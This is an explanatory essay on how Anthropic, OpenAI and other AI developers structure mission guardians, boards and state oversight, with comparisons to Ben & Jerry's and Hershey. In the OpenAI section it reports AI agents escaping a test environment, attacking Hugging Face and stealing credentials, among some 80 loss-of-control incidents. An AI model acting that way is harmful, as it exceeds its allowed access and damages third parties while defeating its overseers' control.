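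The same protection would also prevent investors from stopping the founders if the founders wanted to go ahead and the investors feared a disaster. Popular AI similarly argues that the structure as a whole can protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also leaves decisions about safety and acceptable use to a small group. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether these seven people will be more careful than shareholders would have been. Their record of warning about AI is some evidence that they will. But they also run a company that faces fierce competition, and a founder who believes a rival would be worse can easily justify taking risks.

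Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the Trust with the employees' help. Together, the founders and employees can overrule it on the designated seat, and therefore on its majority, but they can't reverse every decision it makes. The Trust still has sole control of three seats, and the directors in those seats can demand information, put their objections in the minutes and try to persuade a fourth director.

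The founders, the Trust and the employees are far from equal in power. Some accounts describe a balance among them, which is accurate only as a description of who votes on what. Employees decide only the questions that someone else refers to them. The founders have their votes, hold two of the current board seats and manage the company day to day, so they can act while the trustees are still looking for a director.

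The listing made the Trust more secure against investors but took away some of its power over management. Investors are now much less likely to abolish it, and the public can read its governing documents. But the challenge to the fourth seat appears to be new. loops's account of the September charter describes the Trust electing four directors and mentions no employee vote, and Anthropic planned to authorize Class E stock only when the offering was complete.

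That is a poor trade if the main danger is a reckless founder, but a better one if it is investors who want to replace cautious founders, which was the usual worry in 2023. There is now more reason to worry about founders, because a listing worth more than a trillion dollars has made control of Anthropic far more valuable.

### Who could stop the founders?

The board appoints the chief executive, so four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei or order the company not to release a model. The founders' 50.1% would not entitle them to reverse the decision. The Trust's three uncontested directors would need one more vote, either from the designated director or from someone the founders had elected. The Trust could not dismiss a chief executive itself, and at the next election the founders could vote against any of their own directors who had helped.

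Selling the company or dropping its PBC status requires approval from both the board and shareholders, so either four directors or the founders voting together can block it. Investors could supply the rest of the votes needed for shareholder approval only if the founders were divided.

Releasing a dangerous model needs no shareholder vote, and perhaps no board vote unless the directors insist on one. If the founders favored a release and the Trust's directors agreed, nobody else inside the company would have the legal power to stop it. Employees could refuse to do the work. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue, but would face the obstacles described earlier. Otherwise, only a government could stop the release, if it had a law that applied and learned about the model in time.

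## What have OpenAI and other developers built instead?

At OpenAI, the body that can put the mission ahead of investors' wishes is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, and state attorneys general can go to court if it neglects its charitable purpose. Anthropic's Trust has no comparable public supervisor. Other AI developers have mostly relied on PBC status or on promises, and two of them had dropped the status or lost most of their staff within about two years.

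### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit can earn money and pay salaries, but it cannot sell claims on its profits, so OpenAI depended on donors. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million during its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Training large models soon cost far more.

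In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could own stakes in it, but each stake had a maximum payout. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so a fund that invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything a stake earned above its limit would go to the nonprofit. Later investors had lower multiples. OpenAI also told investors that its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that they would be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

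Unlike PBC status or Anthropic's Trust, the cap changed who received the money. But a 100-fold cap discourages a gamble like the hypothetical $20 billion release only at a company that has already succeeded on an enormous scale. As long as the fund's expected payouts were well below $1 billion, it would keep its full share of any extra profit and could lose no more than its stake, so the release would look as attractive to it as to an ordinary shareholder. If the fund were about to reach its limit, it would want OpenAI to be careful, because the extra profit would go to the nonprofit, while a catastrophe could still wipe out the fund's remaining payments.

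According to press reports in 2023, OpenAI had also agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years.

### The plan to remove the nonprofit

Many investors disliked the capped structure, and in 2024 OpenAI planned to replace it with a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. SoftBank's $40 billion investment, announced in April 2025, depended partly on such a restructuring.

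An ordinary company could have made such a change with the approval of its board and shareholders. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated and held charitable assets. As Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings represented the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened a review in October 2024 and later hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, ran a parallel investigation.

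In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its founding principles. But OpenAI had announced ten days before sending it, after prompting from both attorneys general, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

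The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new PBC. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing, puts that stake at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, plus rights to another $26.8 billion of shares.

OpenAI removed its profit caps. The Foundation now owns about a quarter of the company however well it does, whereas under the old rules it would have received everything above the caps. The charity gains from this change if OpenAI is merely very successful, but loses if AI becomes so profitable that investors would have reached their caps, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

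In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the first plan, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. That seems fair, since without the two attorneys general the nonprofit would probably have ended up with a large endowment and no control.

### What the Foundation can block

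The OpenAI Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock and does not depend on its 26% stake in the company. Anthropic also uses the letter N, but for the stock held by Amazon and Google, which carries no general vote.

Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed by OpenAI and the state, Class N stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. Because "sole" covers only appointment, other stockholders could also have some power of removal, but the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

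The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- merge, or sell a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, other stock that votes on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Investors therefore cannot get around the Foundation by creating a new class of voting stock or selling the business to a company they control. But the Foundation has these powers only while it keeps its Class N stock, and under the memorandum its own board decides whether to give up that stock. Anthropic's Trust can give up its power in a similar way.

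### Safety decisions without regard to profit

Under both states' agreements, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This rule is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing requirement. In the hypothetical release, OpenAI's directors would have to disregard the $18.5 billion that shareholders expected to gain.

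OpenAI's directors could still consider money indirectly, by arguing that the mission requires the company to stay ahead of less careful rivals and that staying ahead requires revenue. They could sincerely believe this, and a judge would find it very hard to distinguish the argument from an ordinary wish for profit. But the rule does prevent them from arguing that $18.5 billion for investors justifies a danger to everyone else.

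Much also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The launch date of a new model, for example, could be a safety decision or a commercial decision with some safety consequences. In a September 2026 review of how OpenAI had kept its promises, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that the company had never publicly explained how it distinguishes the two.

The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of the corporation law, which lets a charter change how a board manages the company. But section 365(a) requires the directors of every PBC to balance three interests, and an investor might argue that a charter cannot make them ignore one. No court has ruled on this. The argument would probably not defeat a cautious board, because the safe harbor protects informed and disinterested directors anyway. It would be a greater obstacle to someone trying to enforce the rule against a board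 that had put profit first.

### A committee that can stop a release

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. The committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even when a model's risks fall within the company's own limits. The California memorandum also required the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security actions.

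This is a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have. If the PBC's directors approved the hypothetical release, the committee could stop it without removing any of them.

The committee has used its power at least a little. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

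A power over releases is also less useful when the danger arises before release. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed cyber tests three days later. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could presumably have ordered a halt. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. The company has since said the committee will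 oversee its investigation of the attack, and in August it announced new safeguards and a slower pace of training.

### What can the attorneys general do?

The Foundation must give the states at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The 21 days don't start until California has all the material facts. California must also get advance notice of any plan to move either headquarters out of the state and of material changes to the safety committee's authority. The state can hire experts to study a proposed transaction at the Foundation's expense.

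None of this requires OpenAI to warn California before releasing a model that its own researchers consider unsafe, although it would have to warn the state before moving its head office out of California. The memorandum provides for meetings every three months with the PBC's senior staff and twice a year with members of the Foundation's board, where the state can ask about safety. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires of a PBC.

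The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing. If OpenAI took away the committee's power to stop releases, California could ask the court to order the company to restore it. A breach of the rule about ignoring profit would be much harder to prove, since directors are unlikely to record in their minutes that they approved a risky model to make money.

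Both states can also use charity law. The Foundation's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public, and an attorney general can sue them if they neglect those duties. Delaware's agreement is a statement that Jennings does not object to the restructuring, on conditions that OpenAI accepted. If OpenAI broke those conditions, Delaware could presumably make a similar case in the Court of Chancery.

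The attorneys general probably had the most leverage before the restructuring closed. OpenAI needed their cooperation to raise money, so the attorneys general could obtain concessions without winning a trial. Now they have to notice a breach, prove it and persuade a judge to order a remedy.

An attorney general has goals other than safety. The memorandum opens with several clauses about jobs and economic growth, and its first commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta counted that commitment among the concessions. An elected official who wants to keep a large employer in the state has some reason to avoid confronting it.

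On November 16, 2026, Bonta nevertheless sued OpenAI on California's behalf over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the attack as one of at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants.

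The suit relies on California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, so Bonta could have sued any developer whose agents had done the same things, whether or not a charity controlled it. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 for 80 incidents, but the court might count differently, such as by the number of people misled. An injunction would matter far more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. A shareholder suing over the balancing requirement would have very little chance of getting such an order.

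### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the PBC, but almost all of its directors also sit on the PBC's board. At first Kolter was the only exception. The California memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add a second. In September 2026 the Foundation announced that it had appointed Paul Christiano, who attends the PBC's board meetings as a non-voting observer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, that left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards.

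If the PBC's board approved a reckless release, the Foundation's board could replace the directors responsible, but most of the people voting would be those same directors. The memorandum's main remedy is annual training to remind them that their duties are to the mission. Training can explain the conflict between the two roles, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because the same people still hold both.

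One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors know what is happening inside the company, while Anthropic's trustees have to ask. If the two boards had entirely different members, the company's managers might find it easier to withhold information from the Foundation.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) consider the overlap between the two boards from the investors' side. In their view, the Foundation has put its own people in charge of the business, where they can sacrifice profits and investors cannot remove them. Critics such as Not For Private Gain worry that these people will come to think like managers of a very valuable company. The critics' worry seems more pressing at the moment, because the directors who sit on both boards spend much of their time on the company's growth.

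Some recent appointments add to that worry. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined in July. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* also objects to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, saying that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and another director own shares in Cerebras. The memorandum requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

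Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who once led alignment research at OpenAI, has joined OpenAI's safety committee. His appointment is an improvement because it gives OpenAI's oversight body the kind of expertise that Anthropic's trustees lacked in October 2026. But he and Kolter have only two of the 11 votes on the full board.

The committee's members work part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is an odd way to describe the Foundation, because its committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

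The Foundation could solve the staffing problem itself. Under the memorandum, the PBC must provide the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee is short of help, it is probably because the Foundation's board, made up mostly of PBC directors, has not insisted on more.

### What did Musk's lawsuit decide?

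Musk also objected to OpenAI's transformation, accusing Altman and another leader of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. He sought about $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that the company needed the new structure to compete with Google.

The trial in Oakland, California, included three weeks of testimony. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

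The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. If Musk won, he might get another chance to argue about the mission. For now, the case has settled nothing about what a company owes the charity that created it.

The trial shows how a time limit can defeat this kind of challenge. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, with the capped-profit company in 2019, several rounds of investment and then the PBC. A donor may have little harm to point to after the first stage, but may be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious. The trial also put useful evidence on the public record, including Kolter's account of the two delayed releases.

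### A possible stock market listing

Dina reported in July 2026 that OpenAI might list its shares in 2027. The Foundation would keep its powers after a listing as long as it kept its Class N stock, and it would have to approve any charter change that weakened them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that these powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing.

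A listing would also make it easier for investors to sue over balancing, as it did at Anthropic. The minimum stake needed to sue would fall from 2% of the company to $2 million. A 2% stake was worth about $11 billion at the value implied by the Foundation's tax filing.

### Other developers

Charity law made it difficult for OpenAI to discard its structure, but Musk's own AI company, xAI, faced no such obstacle. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. It did not announce the change, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. Keeping the status might not have helped much after SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit company, bought xAI in February 2026, because a parent company seeking profit can appoint and replace its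 subsidiary's directors.

Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection AI as a PBC in 2022 to build a friendly AI assistant. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a license to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a PBC, and its directors still had to balance profit against the public benefit in its charter, but the people who knew how to build advanced models now worked for a company with no such duty. PBC status binds only the directors of the corporation that has it, so it does not cover employees who leave, and a license can give another company the technology without a sale of the corporation.

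DeepMind's founders tried to add a protective structure after selling the company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, and discussed a legal form without shareholders that British charities often use. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google ended the talks in 2021. Google owned the whole laboratory and had funded its research, so it had little reason to agree. Founders have much more bargaining power before they sell, when investors still need something from them. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

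Mira Murati, a former OpenAI leader, founded Thinking Machines Lab as a PBC in 2025. Murati's vote on the board reportedly outweighs those of all the other directors combined. This protects the company from impatient investors, but it also lets one person decide almost alone how to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. No outside trust or charity can replace Murati if that judgment turns out to be poor.

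Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 as a conventional for-profit company. It planned to protect itself from commercial pressure by selling nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people, so it would have no customers to lose by waiting. But in November 2025 Sutskever said that the plan might change and that there was value in letting the public see powerful AI earlier. The company may have good reasons to change the plan, and it could do so without amending its charter or asking any official.

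### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Fried and Reiter call OpenAI's guardians fully insulated, because investors cannot vote them out, and Anthropic's only partly insulated. They wrote this before Anthropic's listing. Anthropic's investors can no longer realistically end the Trust on their own, so the two companies are more alike in this respect than they were in May 2026. The biggest remaining differences are that OpenAI's guardian chooses the whole board and can stop a release directly, and that public officials can take it to court.

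| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the company's directors? | the Foundation picks all of them | the Trust picks four of seven, one of them subject to further approval; the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who picks the guardians? | the Foundation's existing directors | the existing trustees |
| Who can override the company's directors? | the Foundation can replace them, and its safety committee can halt a release | the Trust can replace the directors it elects; no outside body can halt a release |
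| Who can override the guardians? | no investor vote can; a court can, if an attorney general proves a breach | a board committee and employees together, on one seat; 85% of ordinary shareholders, once the founders' control has ended |
| Who can sue the company's directors over balancing? | shareholders with 2% of the stock | shareholders with 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less |
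| Who can sue the guardians? | the attorneys general of Delaware and California | Anthropic, and groups of large, long-term stockholders |

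## What happens when mission guardians defy investors?

A mission guardian is a person or body empowered to put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' wishes. Guardians have openly defied investors at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI. They lost both times, even though the investors had no power to vote them out.

### The board Unilever agreed to keep

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company, in Vermont in 1978 and made political causes part of the brand. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million, according to Dairy Business MEA's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins legal battle against Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). To win the deal, Unilever agreed to give Ben & Jerry's an independent board.

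The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive it had chosen. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors, and Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked it to. Fried and Reiter believe this was the first time a company had given self-appointed guardians power to override investors.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably thought would damage that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. A decision about where to sell ice cream could fall under the authority of either the board or Unilever.

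The former directors' court brief, Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, saying the board would be permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. The directors say they kept a Vermont factory open and resisted cheaper ingredients during those years.

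### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s, and also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. A year later the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

The announcement also said that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive had added this against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it. The promise was awkward because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they live, so leaving the settlements might have meant leaving Israel altogether.

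Fried and Reiter write that the board acted over Unilever's objections, but the directors say in their brief that Unilever supported the decision at first. Both sides could cite Unilever's statement at the time, in which the company recognized the board's right to make decisions about the social mission and said it was fully committed to Israel.

More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six decided to sell Unilever securities, including New York, whose pension fund held $111 million of the company's stock. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the states' total at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into struggling companies and presses them to change, bought Unilever shares and urged its chief executive to end the boycott.

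In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the rights he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Fortune (2022) reported that the Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. The deal had already closed by then.

The directors won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The directors say Unilever never paid some of the money.

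### How the owner removed the guardians

In November 2024, less than two years after making peace with Unilever, the directors of Ben & Jerry's sued it again, alleging that it had blocked their statements about Gaza and their choice of charities. In 2025 Unilever cut off its funding of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, about $5 million a year, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

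Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served. That ended the terms of Mittal and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors had left by late January 2026, and that the other two had links to Magnum or Unilever. Soiefer had said the owner could not simply wait out the independent directors, but the retroactive term limit had much the same effect.

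The courts have given the directors little help so far. On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Castel found the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf. According to *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (DairyReporter, 2026), he admitted that this limit was "in tension with" the authority the same agreement gave the board.

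Five days later the company named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace the foundation. Cohen complained that the company had added the directors improperly, and the company replied that the merger agreement called for them (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

Castel allowed the former directors to challenge the new eligibility rules, so Magnum may still lose on that point. Ben & Jerry's charter protected the directors from removal, but Magnum got around this by changing who was eligible to serve. Anthropic's trustees should therefore pay attention to any rule about who may sit on the company's board, even one that doesn't change their voting rights.

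### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's guardians had much more power than Ben & Jerry's. In November 2023, the directors of its nonprofit could choose their own successors and controlled the company that ran the business. Microsoft owned 49% of that company and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's approval, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission.

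The board had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. Brockman, who lost his position as chair, resigned the same day. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Some came out later. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, and Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. More came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives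 against one another. At the 2026 trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports.

Many press accounts described the dismissal as a fight over AI safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review, which OpenAI commissioned after the old board had lost the dispute, instead blamed a breakdown in trust. The two explanations overlap because part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mostly from the people who run the company, so a board that can't believe its chief executive can do little about safety.

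### Why Altman came back

The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers all pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it would not reassure several hundred people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

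On November 19 the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, along with colleagues from OpenAI. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier.

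The many signatures on the letter are weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman than they seem. Many employees had been about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive, at a valuation of about $86 billion, and OpenAI's collapse would have left those shares nearly worthless. Some probably signed because everyone around them was signing.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to quit believable. Without it, 700 people would each have had to find a new job. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and held a license to its technology, so the same people could have continued much the same work for an owner with no charitable mission. If the directors had held out, they might have kept full control of a company with almost no employees.

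On November 22 the directors gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, and he rejoined the board the following March. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Microsoft received the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### Did the guardians defeat their own mission?

Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push them toward profit. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot vote them out, and no bonus can reward them for serving a goal as open-ended as the benefit of humanity, so little stops them from making a terrible decision. In the worst case, "double trouble", they harm both investors and the mission.

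Fried and Reiter say this happened at both companies. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and Zinger, whose license was about to expire, gained permanent rights. OpenAI's investors nearly lost everything, Altman kept his job, and most of the directors who had challenged him lost their board seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found competitors. The paper concludes that OpenAI may well have become less safe.

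The argument usefully corrects the idea that more power for guardians always means more protection. But it draws on only three companies, and one of them, Anthropic, has had no public crisis. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

The financial harm is hard to measure. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the 2021 announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results the week of the announcement, as rising commodity prices reduced its profit margins, and its £50 billion bid for a consumer health business failed the following January. The states sold less than $1 billion of securities in a company worth about $150 billion. The ice cream dispute probably caused only a small part of the fall, but that could still be serious. Two percent of $20 billion is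 $400 million, more than Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's.

OpenAI's investors were at real risk for five days, but those who kept their stakes did very well. A funding round in October 2024 valued the company at $157 billion.

The claim that guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted is also somewhat overstated. Zinger was already selling ice cream in the settlements in 2021 and would presumably have continued if the board had said nothing. The board strengthened Zinger's legal position, a bad result by the board's own standards, but Zinger did not get the rights to the English name. Altman was chief executive before and after OpenAI's crisis, so the main loss to the mission was a board willing to dismiss him. Sutskever and Murati left months later, and nobody knows whether they would have stayed without the crisis.

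Counting public failures also misses cases where guardians prevail without a public dispute. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably well for two decades. If OpenAI's safety committee has delayed two models without open conflict, as its chair testified, a study of open conflicts will not count those delays as successes.

### Would a failsafe have helped?

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely to have such a collapse, mainly because a large majority of its stockholders could end the Trust. They expect this failsafe to keep trustees from going too far. If investors really dislike what the guardians plan to do, Fried told Gioino, "I expect the guardians will back off."

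A guardian who backs down whenever investors object protects nobody in the cases that matter. Fried and Reiter respond that they expect investors to leave the Trust alone when humanity is really at risk, because most investors would not strongly oppose caution then, and the rest would fear public criticism or government action.

This is plausible if the danger is obvious. But in the hypothetical $20 billion release, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Investors could sincerely consider a refusal unreasonable, and if they forced the release through, they would be right about the outcome 999 times out of 1,000. Trustees would then be under the most pressure in a case where society needs them to hold firm.

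By Fried and Reiter's reasoning, Anthropic's listing has made a collapse there more likely, because outside investors now have almost no chance of using the failsafe. But Unilever and Microsoft prevailed without a failsafe, so investors who lack one are not helpless. If OpenAI's investors had had one in 2023, they might have ended the crisis sooner, though Altman would probably still have returned to run the company.

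According to the paper, if only one or two developers have guardians, their competitors will take up the profitable projects those guardians refuse. A guardian could then win the argument with investors and still do little to reduce the danger.

### Companies controlled by foundations

Boards that appoint their own members have controlled some large companies for generations without anything like OpenAI's crisis. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes and 28% of the shares in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. A charitable trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children holds roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate company Hershey.

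Danish research on foundation ownership is fairly encouraging. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Earlier studies had found them about as profitable as companies with ordinary owners.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen compared more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies using data from 2003 to 2008. They scored each on "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's leadership was from the company's. Companies with greater distance tended to have better financial results. The study cannot show that separation caused those results, since successful companies may find it easier to support two separate boards. Still, it gives some reason to doubt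 that OpenAI should have nearly the same people on both of its boards.

The Hershey case shows that this kind of control can cost investors a lot. In July 2002 the trustees announced they might sell the company, and its stock jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, arguing it would harm the local community. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the stock fell to $65.

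*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates that, after accounting for wider market movements, Hershey's shares rose more than 25% when the trustees announced a plan to sell the company and fell nearly 12% when they dropped it. Cancelling the sale to protect the town cost investors an estimated $2.7 billion in potential gains, but the company did not collapse, its staff did not leave, and the trust still controls it.

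Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the foundations behind those companies profit when the companies do. Hershey's trustees need dividends to pay for a school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs them for medical research. OpenAI's guardians, however, may have to give up profit to fulfill their mission.

This is largely right. The Danish studies measured profits and survival, not whether a foundation could stop a company from making money in harmful ways. Their findings do count against the broader suspicion that people who answer to nobody will eventually wreck a business. The OpenAI Foundation has become a little more like the Danish foundations because it holds about 26% of OpenAI. That stake gives it a reason to avoid ruining the company, but also a reason to approve a risky release.

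### What does a guardian need besides votes?

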